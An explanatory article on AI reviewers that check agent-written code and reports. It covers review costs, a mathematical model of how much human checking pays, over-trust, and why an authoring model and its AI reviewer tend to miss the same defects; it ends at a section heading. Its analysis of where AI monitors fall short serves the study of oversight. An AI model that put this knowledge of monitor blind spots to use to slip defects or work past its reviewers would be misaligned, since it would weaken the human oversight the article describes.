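# AI reviewers as a way to cut the human cost of checking agent output

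## What AI reviewers do and what checking costs

An AI reviewer is a language model that inspects work done by a person or another model and reports faults or gives a verdict. Software teams use AI reviewers to check proposed code changes, newsrooms use them to check drafts, and some office software has a second model criticise and revise a report before the user receives it. Much of the work they review now comes from AI agents, language models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. The model or agent that produced a piece of work is called its authoring model.

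Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes the demand for AI reviewers to agents writing code faster than anyone reads it. Review used to keep up without anyone planning for it because senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Review queues have since grown, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, according to a company figure that Osmani cites.

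Human review already took a lot of time. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for dropping it, puts the time at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, and the median respondent reported spending 6–10 hours a week on review. They sampled people who had recently commented on code, so the sample probably leans towards busier reviewers. An AI reviewer might cut those hours, but they are only part of the verification cost, which is the human time spent checking, handling flags and repairing, plus the later cost of defects that get through.

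### A code change, from pull request to merge

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to change how a web service treats expired logins. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the shared codebase. Newman and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who inspect the changed lines and attach comments. The author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

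The AI reviewer typically checks a change before a human does. Engineers can select Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, from the same menu as human reviewers, or an administrator can set it to run on every pull request. GitHub says a review usually takes under 30 seconds. The comments often include replacement code, which the engineer can accept in a few clicks or ask an agent to apply. A rival product, Code Review from the AI developer Anthropic, is slower but more thorough. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search the change for bugs in parallel, a verification step filters out false positives, and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15–25.

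Suppose the AI reviewer leaves three comments on the login change. One points to a real fault (an expired session keeps its access to one page), one is based on a misreading of the code, and one suggests a tidier variable name. The engineer has to deal with all three. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers to read each recommendation, decide whether it applies, update the code if that adds value, and then resolve the comment or reply with a justification. An agent can write the fix, but the engineer still has to decide what to do about each comment. GitHub warns that if the engineer asks Copilot for another review after the fix, it may repeat comments the engineer has already dismissed. The human reviewer then reads the change alongside the AI comments and approves it, and the code is merged.

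### A report, from draft to editor

Checking prose takes an extra step, because a person or program must first split it into statements that a source could confirm or contradict. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes the design of an early prototype that the German magazine Der Spiegel built for this. A fact-checker pastes in the draft, and a language model extracts the factual statements, such as names, dates, places and specific claims. AI agents compare each statement with what the model learned in training and with web search results, and the tool gives each one a confidence score. The fact-checker receives the low-scoring statements with sources attached and investigates them. The corrected draft then goes to an editor.

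The model may miss a false statement by failing to extract it, so that it is never checked, or by giving it a high score. A fact-checker who reviews only the flagged statements will not see these errors.

In a critique pipeline, one model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the draft is revised. This happens either before a person reads the draft or in place of a person reading it. Microsoft sells one as part of Researcher, a tool in its Copilot office assistant that compiles reports from the web and a user's files. A GPT model from OpenAI writes the report, then Anthropic's Claude makes a second pass to strengthen its structure and completeness and to tie key statements to citations. Microsoft likens the second model to an expert reviewer in an announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model*. The user still has to decide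 how much of the revised report to check.

### Filter, aid or replacement

The same AI reviewer can check agent output before a human does, alongside a human or instead of one, and the effect on cost differs in each case.

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses an AI reviewer as a filter. One model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that the second model rejected about one in six attempts in October 2026 across the newsrooms that share the system. People still check whatever passes, so the filter can save at most the time that journalists would have spent fixing or discarding the rejected sixth. Wrongly rejecting a headline takes little human time, since it mostly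 just uses more computation.

An AI reviewer used as an aid comments on work that a person reads anyway. Copilot works this way by default, since its reviews do not count towards the approvals that a pull request needs. The Ministry of Justice also requires human review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, in which 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. An aid therefore adds work at first. It can reduce the total work by shortening the human's own search or, even if the review takes longer, by exposing defects that would have taken more work to fix later.

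A replacement reviewer removes human reading entirely for some of the work. Meta built its RADAR system for this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a component in which a language model makes a yes-or-no decision on whether a change is safe enough to land without human review, and approves only with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. General products have followed. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the merge rules. Administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. Anthropic's Code Review product originally left approval to people, but by late November the company was offering a service that reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those that a team's policy allows, according to *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude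 Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, describes the service as a beta. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that AI review has already replaced some human review at the one firm it covers.

Replacing human reviewers with AI is certain to save reading time immediately, but the cost of defects that a person would have caught is uncertain. *The End of Code Review* argues that this cost is now small enough to ignore, because agents scan every file and catch more defects each year, leaving fewer for a human to find, while an hour of human review costs as much as ever. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents, while the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, require it for every pull request, as Newman and colleagues note. The case for replacement depends on how many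 defects agents miss that people would find, which cannot be determined from a high average catch rate alone.

### Where the cost falls

A checker must first read and understand the work, and how long that takes depends heavily on who the checker is. At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, an AI model writes a short version of each finished story. The newspaper's development editor told Trattner that the reporter who wrote the story needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that an editor's review takes another minute or two. Writing it by hand takes three to five minutes. These are one editor's estimates, and at the high end the two checks together take about as long as the writing. The reporter also knows the right answer beforehand, which most checkers do not. A colleague who did not do the work must first work out what a right answer would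 look like. An engineer who delegated a change to an agent may be in much the same position, despite being nominally its author.

A search for defects has no clear stopping point, because finding nothing may mean that the work is sound or that the checker didn't look hard enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more efficient if only time is measured, but the extra twenty-eight minutes saved will become work for whoever finds the wrong figures. The amount of checking needed also depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields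 from documents, where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, with judgement-heavy tasks, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

False alarms take time because someone has to check each flag to find out whether it marks a real defect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, allows five minutes for every flag, true or false. Halving or doubling that figure in the simulation halves or doubles the cost of the approach that relies on AI flags alone.

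When a flag is right, the author usually has to fix the work or send it back to the agent, and the reviewer may then have to read it again. An AI reviewer that runs before the human can save that second reading. The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed rated moving review work upstream to authors and tools among the most helpful strategies. They also reported work moving the other way, when authors submit large agent-written changes they have not looked after properly. The reviewer then has to make sense of those changes, which takes some of the time the author saved.

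The consequences of an escaped defect, one still present when the work is accepted, fall on whoever encounters it later, such as a customer, a reader or an engineer on night duty. Lijo observes that this person is often not the one who did the checking. How serious the consequences are depends on what breaks. Osmani compares a side project with a handful of users, where there may be none, with a system that holds money and personal data. Few organisations could quantify these consequences, since only 22% of respondents in the survey Kerner reports said their organisation tracks escaped defects.

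### Catches, misses and false alarms

Two ratios describe how well a reviewer separates defective work from sound work. In a hypothetical example, agents open 200 pull requests, 20 of which contain one defect each, and an AI reviewer flags or passes each pull request.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a defect | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Has no defect | 15 | 165 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

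The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of real defects that the reviewer flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real defects, here 15 of 30, or 50%. The other 15 flags are false alarms. If each flag takes five minutes to check, people spend 150 minutes checking all 30, half of it on false alarms. The total works out to ten minutes for each defect caught.

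Precision depends on the work as well as on the reviewer, so a better authoring model can make the same reviewer look worse. If the agents improve until only 4 of the 200 changes have a defect, a reviewer that still catches three-quarters of defects and flags one sound change in twelve will catch 3 defects and raise about 16 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 16%, and each defect caught takes about 32 minutes of checking.

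Flagging fewer cases can make a reviewer more precise, but it also lets more defects through. If the reviewer in the table flagged only the ten cases it was surest of and nine were real, precision would rise to 90%, but the catch rate would fall to 45% and 11 defects would pass. That may be acceptable for an aid, because a person reads the change afterwards and could still find them, but it would be a poor tradeoff for a replacement, because the 11 defects would go straight to users.

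Published figures often cover either precision or the catch rate, but not both. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This is only a loose measure of precision, since an engineer can ignore a poor comment without marking it. It doesn't measure the catch rate, which requires counting the defects the reviewer missed.

Neither ratio measures everything code review is for. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that teams also use it to share understanding of the system, teach junior engineers and build collective ownership. Houck also argues that human approval gives teams someone to hold accountable for a change. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, agrees that shared understanding and teaching matter, but would have engineers get them earlier by designing and programming together, and would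 keep human review for exceptional changes.

The five missed defects in the table make the cost of checking harder to judge. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent may miss a fault on review for the same reason it wrote it, and two models with similar training may err on the same items more often than chance would predict. A reviewer could therefore do well on a general test but poorly on the defects that the model it reviews tends to produce. Microsoft pairs GPT with Claude so that models from two developers work on the same report, and how much that helps depends on how far their mistakes overlap.

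## A cost model of when an AI reviewer saves human time

Whether an AI reviewer saves human time depends on how much less a person can safely check after it has run. Lijo gives a model that counts the minutes spent checking and the minutes lost later to defects the check missed. The model describes a person checking a draft alone, so applying it to an AI reviewer takes one further step. The example figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of people at work.

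### Time saved and the price of a defect

Lijo compares two complete workflows, one with an AI tool and one without, and times each until the worker hands over the finished work. Time saved is the reduction in time with the tool, as a share of the time without it. Excess escaped defects are the probability that finished work has a defect when people use the tool, minus the same probability when they don't. Measuring this takes an independent auditor who inspects work from both workflows without knowing which workflow produced it. The excess can be negative, because a tool may catch the worker's mistakes.

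A tool that is faster and lets fewer defects through is an easy choice. If it is faster but lets more through, someone has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. The model leaves that decision to the user and gives the break-even defect cost, which is the cost per escaped defect at which the tool stops paying:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

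Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. It breaks even if each extra defect takes 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, to deal with later, so it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than ten hours.

Lijo also applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants did a task the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The break-even defect cost is about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than that, which is slightly longer than doing the whole task by hand.

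### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose a draft has a defect with probability q, and a person checks it for V minutes. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it in that time is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the mean time to find a defect. This formula comes from the theory of search, and it assumes that each further minute has the same chance of turning up a defect the checker hasn't found yet. If k is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

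A defect that the checker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, often to someone else. The expected total, leaving out the time spent briefing the AI and waiting for it, is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Checking is worth starting if the first minute saves more than a minute. The draft has a defect with probability q, a minute of searching finds it with a chance of about 1/k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The first minute therefore pays for itself if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which gives a threshold defect rate:

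q* = k/(c − R)

Below q*, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, checking pays at first, but each further minute is worth less, because the checker has probably found the defect already if there was one. The value of a further minute shrinks in proportion to exp(−V/k) and drops to exactly one minute when

V = k ln(q/q*)

With k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If one draft in five has a defect, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.20/0.0085), or about 15.8 minutes.

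A person who stops at that point lets defects through at a rate of q*, whatever the initial q. A better authoring model therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work until its own defect rate drops below q* and checking stops. The time saved depends on the ratio by which the defect rate falls, so going from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes of checking here, the same as going from 50% to 5%.

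These results assume that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that detection follows the formula above, that there are no false alarms, and that a repaired draft is sound. They also assume that the checker knows q, picks V to minimise the expected total, and reads for the full V minutes even after finding a problem.

The exact formulas are fairly fragile. Lijo tried two other detection curves, and in both the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the defect rate and the escape rate no longer stayed constant. Stopping at the first defect has a milder effect. The escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective and 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more defects escape with a better authoring model. The formulas also fail for short documents, because a checker can check the whole document. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, nine lookups covered every figure and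 caught every planted error. A large code change may have several defects, and fixing one may introduce another, so the one-defect and sound-repair assumptions look doubtful for much agent-written code.

For any detection curve, a person who believes the work has fewer defects will spend no more time checking it and will let through at least as many defects.

### Adding an AI reviewer

The extension to an AI reviewer is made here and is not in Lijo's paper. Suppose an AI reviewer inspects each draft first and catches a share r of the defects, and the agent repairs them without human help. The defect rate that the person faces drops from q to q(1 − r). As long as that is still above q*, the best checking time drops by

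k ln(1/(1 − r))

With the same figures as before, a reviewer that catches 60% of defects lowers the defect rate from 20% to 8% and the best checking time from 15.8 to 11.2 minutes. Checking time falls by only 29% because the person still has to search every draft for the remaining defects.

False alarms reduce this saving. If each takes 1.5 minutes to dismiss, three per draft take 4.5 minutes, almost all of the 4.6 minutes saved. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates.

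| Share of defects caught | Defect rate left | Best checking time (minutes) | Checking saved (minutes) | False alarms per draft that cancel the saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20% | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 14% | 14.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 8% | 11.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 2% | 4.3 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 96% | 0.8% | 0 | 15.8 | 10.5 |

At three false alarms per draft, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate would raise 25 false alarms for each real catch, because only one draft in five has a defect. Even at that rate, the reviewer would not add to total human time, because the person spends less time checking every draft, including the sound ones. The person also saves an average of 1.2 minutes per draft on repairs because the agent has already fixed some of the defects. This small saving would offset most of the time spent on a fourth false alarm.

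But the time per flag matters as much as the number of flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* allows five minutes per flag, and at that rate a single false alarm per draft would cancel the time saved on checking. In the paper's simulation, review guided by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as review that also used AI flags when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check. The ratio fell to 4.2 when each flag took ten minutes.

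The last row of the table shows when the AI reviewer could reasonably replace the human check. With these figures, it would have to catch about 96% of defects, the same share a person would catch in 15.8 minutes. A lower catch rate can justify a shorter human check, but not skipping it.

For the AI reviewer to save checking time, the person also has to check less in response. Someone who still checks for 15.8 minutes after the AI reviewer has caught 60% of defects saves no checking time, but the share of drafts that go out with a defect falls from 0.85% to 0.34%. Together with the saving on repairs, that reduction is worth about 4.2 minutes per draft, before subtracting the time spent on false alarms. Most of this benefit comes later and may go to someone else, so a study that only times human reviewers would not measure it.

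The real saving could be smaller for two reasons. First, r has to be the catch rate on the authoring model's own defects, and shared blind spots may lower that rate. Second, an AI reviewer may catch mostly easy defects, leaving the person with ones that take longer to find. If the remaining defects took ten minutes to find on average instead of five, the best checking time would be 15.5 minutes, almost as long as with no AI reviewer, and twice as many defects would escape.

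An AI reviewer could also help by making defects easier to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source. Halving k from 5 to 2.5 minutes, with 20% of drafts still defective, cuts the best checking time to 9.6 minutes and halves the escape rate to 0.42%. Both results are lower than those from removing 60% of the defects. Lijo notes more generally that faster checking reduces both escapes and total time, whereas higher accuracy mainly saves time.

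### The cost of over-trust

A person who underestimates the defect rate will check too little and will look faster for it. Suppose the true rate is q but the person believes it is q/m. They check for k ln(m) fewer minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect rises from q* to m times q*. Each extra escape costs c − R minutes more than finding and repairing the defect would have, and q* × (c − R) is simply k. The extra escapes therefore cost k(m − 1) minutes per draft, and after subtracting the checking time saved, the overall loss is

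k(m − 1 − ln m)

This holds when the true rate is high enough that even the over-trusting person checks a little. With k = 5 and m = 10, the person appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Overestimating the defect rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes, so being too suspicious wastes much less time than being too trusting.

This error is easy to make with an AI reviewer, because the person has to judge how good the reviewer is as well as how good the draft is. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of defects but the person believes it catches 90%. They expect 2% of drafts to be defective when the true figure is 8%, so m is 4. They check for 4.3 minutes instead of the 11.2 that the true rate calls for, and 3.4% of drafts go out with a defect. Including repairs and the time lost later to missed defects, each draft takes about 25.1 minutes in expectation. With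 no AI reviewer and a well-informed checker, the figure is 22.8 minutes. The reviewer therefore adds about 2.3 minutes per draft, even though it raises no false alarms and checking time is nearly three-quarters lower than without it.

### When a person can stop checking

Skipping the human check makes sense only if the defect rate is below q*, which someone has to establish by auditing drafts. If the true rate were exactly q*, the chance of n clean drafts in a row would be (1 − q*)^n. The auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower once that chance falls below 5%. This takes about 3/q* clean audits in a row, because ln 20 ≈ 3.

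With q* at 0.85%, the auditor needs 352 carefully checked drafts from the same kind of task, all free of defects. At 16 minutes each, that takes about 94 hours. If an escaped defect costs 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the number rises to about 3,600 drafts. An organisation that wants to drop human review after an AI reviewer has run would need to audit the output of the whole pipeline, and repeat the audits whenever it changes the authoring model or the reviewer. The audits also have to catch nearly every defect, since an auditor who misses defects will count defective drafts as clean.

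An AI judge can sometimes make audits cheaper. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses a method in which people label a sample of outputs to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge then evaluates many more. This costs less than direct human auditing only when the price of a human label is above a break-even amount. For some combinations of model and judge, the method is never cheaper, because calibrating the judge takes at least as many human labels as auditing the outputs directly.

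### Review time as a ceiling

However good the authoring model is, the work takes at least as long as briefing the model, waiting for the draft and checking it. Lijo illustrates this with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from when GPT-5 was among the strongest models. *GDPval* gave models tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the results with a professional's own work. On the 220 tasks used to estimate time savings, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its drafts to the expert's work 39% of the time.

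GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times faster than the expert does the task (404 divided by 4.5), but the speedup falls to 1.12 times if an expert reviews each draft and redoes the 61% that lose. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a speedup of 1.39 times if the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, reviewing one draft and redoing it if it lost took longer than doing the work by hand.

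Even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. The speedup could be at most 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6 times. A better authoring model can't raise this limit unless its drafts also take less time to review.

An AI reviewer that halved the expert's review time would raise the maximum speedup to about 6.8 times. With GPT-5's win rate, though, the speedup from a single try would rise only from 1.12 to about 1.3 times, because most of the time goes to redoing failed drafts. An AI reviewer that speeds up review therefore helps most when the drafts are already good.

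These figures are rough. The 109 minutes is how long graders took in a study, and a professional may take more or less time before putting their name to the work. The calculation also treats a losing draft as worthless, although experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses most often judged the draft acceptable but weaker. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the losses.

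### Rival models

Other models of delegation and checking differ from Lijo's mainly in who bears the losses from mistakes, which work people check, and how the amount of checking grows with output.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides both whether to use AI and how hard to check its output. The worker weighs personal gains and losses, which differ from the employer's. The best choice for the worker is always to do the task by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can change which option is best, so checking may stop suddenly rather than gradually. Better AI can even lower the quality of the work, because people who are poor at checking may delegate tasks they would have done better themselves.

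In this model, checking can fall short even when nobody is mistaken. The same thing happens in Lijo's formulas if the checker bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an escaped defect. The checker's threshold is then 10% instead of 0.85%. When 20% of drafts are defective, they check for 3.5 minutes, and one draft in ten goes out with a defect. Telling them the true defect rate wouldn't help, because they already know it. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking does help when the employer can observe it.

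Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert labels on 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched on only 39.5%, slightly better than the AI alone at 36.8%. The model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's results can't test the theory, and they don't present them as a test.

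The extension above gives every draft the same check, but people could also use an AI reviewer's scores to choose which drafts to look at. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a quick, unreliable check that runs before a slow, reliable one. If the quick check's scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to set two cut-offs, reject drafts that score below the lower one, accept drafts that score above the higher one, and send the rest to the slow check. The scores also have to be decisive, because if every draft gets the same middling score, they all go to the slow check.

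How much this saves depends heavily on the task. On Sudoku, the method needed 46% fewer expensive checks than checking every step, and it solved 43.1% of puzzles instead of 44.2%. On the hardest set of maths problems, it used 2 expensive checks per problem instead of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%. The method also sends a random sample of the accepted and rejected items to the expensive check, because otherwise nobody would notice if the cheap check stopped working. A company that lets an AI reviewer approve changes would need to set aside human time for similar spot checks.

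In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. Better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but twice the work still takes twice the effort unless people can stop specifying, checking and correcting altogether. Liang's simulations show the same pattern, though they build in the assumptions that produce it. The main exception is routine work that software can check, such as simple bug fixes. On novel work, automatic tests reduce human effort, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

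This is compatible with Lijo's logarithm, which applies to one draft at a time. In the worked example, the AI reviewer cuts checking from 15.8 to 11.2 minutes per draft. If the agents then produce 41% more drafts, people spend as many hours checking as before. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer to keep up with growing output may see no drop in review hours, even if the reviewer works well.

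*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy, with a cost of verification that rises with the expert's wage and the time it takes for a mistake to show. A failed software build shows up in seconds, while a bad investment may take years, and whoever approved it is responsible in the meantime. Companies that don't pay for the damage have little reason to spend money on checking. Using AI to check AI replaces expensive human time with cheap computation, but if the two systems fail in the same ways, the measured cost of checking falls while more errors get through. The model includes a term for this correlation, but the paper doesn't estimate its size.

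## Why shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose an agent leaves a defect in 20% of tasks and an AI reviewer misses 20% of defects in general. If the reviewer does equally well on the agent's defects, a defect will escape in 4% of tasks (20% of 20%). More will escape if the agent and reviewer have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, using programs that different people had written independently.

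### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand will fail together on one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more.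 A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

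About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they had analysed all involved students from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove one-off slips first and leave the misconceptions that people share. If agents' mistakes are filtered in the same way, those left for an AI reviewer after testing will include an unusually high proportion of shared ones.

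A second or third version still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were worse than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Groups of three that had any failures averaged about 416, roughly as many as a typical faulty program had alone. A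 majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### How independent work fails together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, shows that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no influence on each other. It compares the programs to two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the two were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Instead, both land tails in 26% of tosses, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second. If one coin lands tails, the second condition probably holds, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

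If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Eckhardt and Lee define an input's difficulty as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The chance that two programs both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Even very reliable programs fail together more often than independent ones would if their few failures cluster on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a system would need five programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty it needs seventeen.

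An agent and its reviewer do different jobs, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) used a separate measure for each method of developing a program. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) does the same for a software author and whoever checks the software.

For a task x, let a(x) be the chance the agent makes a defect, and b(x) the chance the reviewer misses it. Let A and B be their averages over all tasks. Suppose the reviewer's chance of missing a defect on any one task doesn't depend on whether the agent made one. The chance that a defect is made and missed on task x is then a(x) × b(x), and the overall escape rate is the average of this product over all tasks.

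The covariance of a and b is the average of (a(x) − A) × (b(x) − B). Multiplying this out gives the average of a(x) × b(x), minus A × B. Rearranging gives

escape rate = A × B + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The first term is the prediction under independence. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more on the tasks where the agent errs more. Dividing the escape rate by A gives the conditional miss rate, the share of the agent's actual defects that the reviewer misses:

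conditional miss rate = B + covariance ÷ A

A benchmark with defects planted evenly across tasks would measure B, not the conditional miss rate.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, and on these the agent errs 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of defects. The other 20% are hard, and both rates are 60%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the expected numbers are:

| | Tasks | Agent's defects | Defects missed |
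|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80 |

The agent errs on 20% of tasks. The reviewer's miss rate is 10% on easy tasks, which make up 80% of the total, and 60% on hard tasks, so it also averages 20% across all tasks. If the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, 4% of tasks would have an escaped defect, but 8% do. The covariance is 0.04, and the reviewer misses 40% of the agent's actual errors. The agent and the reviewer err independently within each group, so the whole difference comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

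These figures fit the earlier cost example, in which one draft in five had a defect. A person who checks after the AI reviewer and assumes independence will expect 4% of drafts to be defective, when the true rate is 8%. They will check for 7.8 minutes instead of the 11.2 they should. This over-trust by a factor of two lets twice as many defects past them, 1.7% of drafts instead of 0.85%. By the over-trust formula, the loss is about 1.5 minutes per draft.

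The AI reviewer is still worth having. Before counting false alarms, it would save about 9.6 minutes per draft if errors were independent. With correlated errors, it saves 5.8 minutes if the person knows the true rate and a little over 4 if they don't. Because the saving is smaller, fewer false alarms are enough to cancel it. Three per draft, at 1.5 minutes each, would cancel it for the person who doesn't know the rate and over-trusts the reviewer, but not for the person who knows it.

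### When the covariance is negative

The covariance is negative if the reviewer is best at finding defects on the tasks where the agent most often makes them. For example, an agent might often get sums wrong in long tables, while a reviewer that recalculates every total in a spreadsheet almost never misses a wrong one. Fewer defects would then escape than if the agent's and reviewer's errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller proved this is possible in theory when different things are difficult for the two methods.

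If two checkers have the same miss rate as each other on every defect, the covariance of their miss rates across defects is a variance, which is never negative. Running the same AI reviewer twice can therefore do no better than two independent checks with the same average miss rate, and does worse if some defects are harder for it to catch than others.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) estimated how often two checks would miss the same fault. They used data from an experiment on two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, in which 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In the second program, code readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults, but the miss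 rates for each fault imply only 17.9%, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. Two code readers would both miss 25.3%. Only 15% of the readers missed one fault that 94% of the testers missed, while 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed.

In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, so a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% if their misses were independent. Two readers would both miss 23.5%. These estimates are rough because each program had only eight faults, and Littlewood and colleagues calculated the combined results from each group's miss rates rather than observing actual pairs. Still, in both programs, adding a different method was better than a second pass of the same one, even though the covariance was negative in only one program.

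The same calculation applies to an AI reviewer followed by a person. If the AI reviewer catches errors that people tend to overlook, the two together may catch more errors than they would if their misses were independent.

### Hard tasks, shared training and shared context

An agent and its reviewer can fail together for three different reasons, and the best remedy depends on which one is at work.

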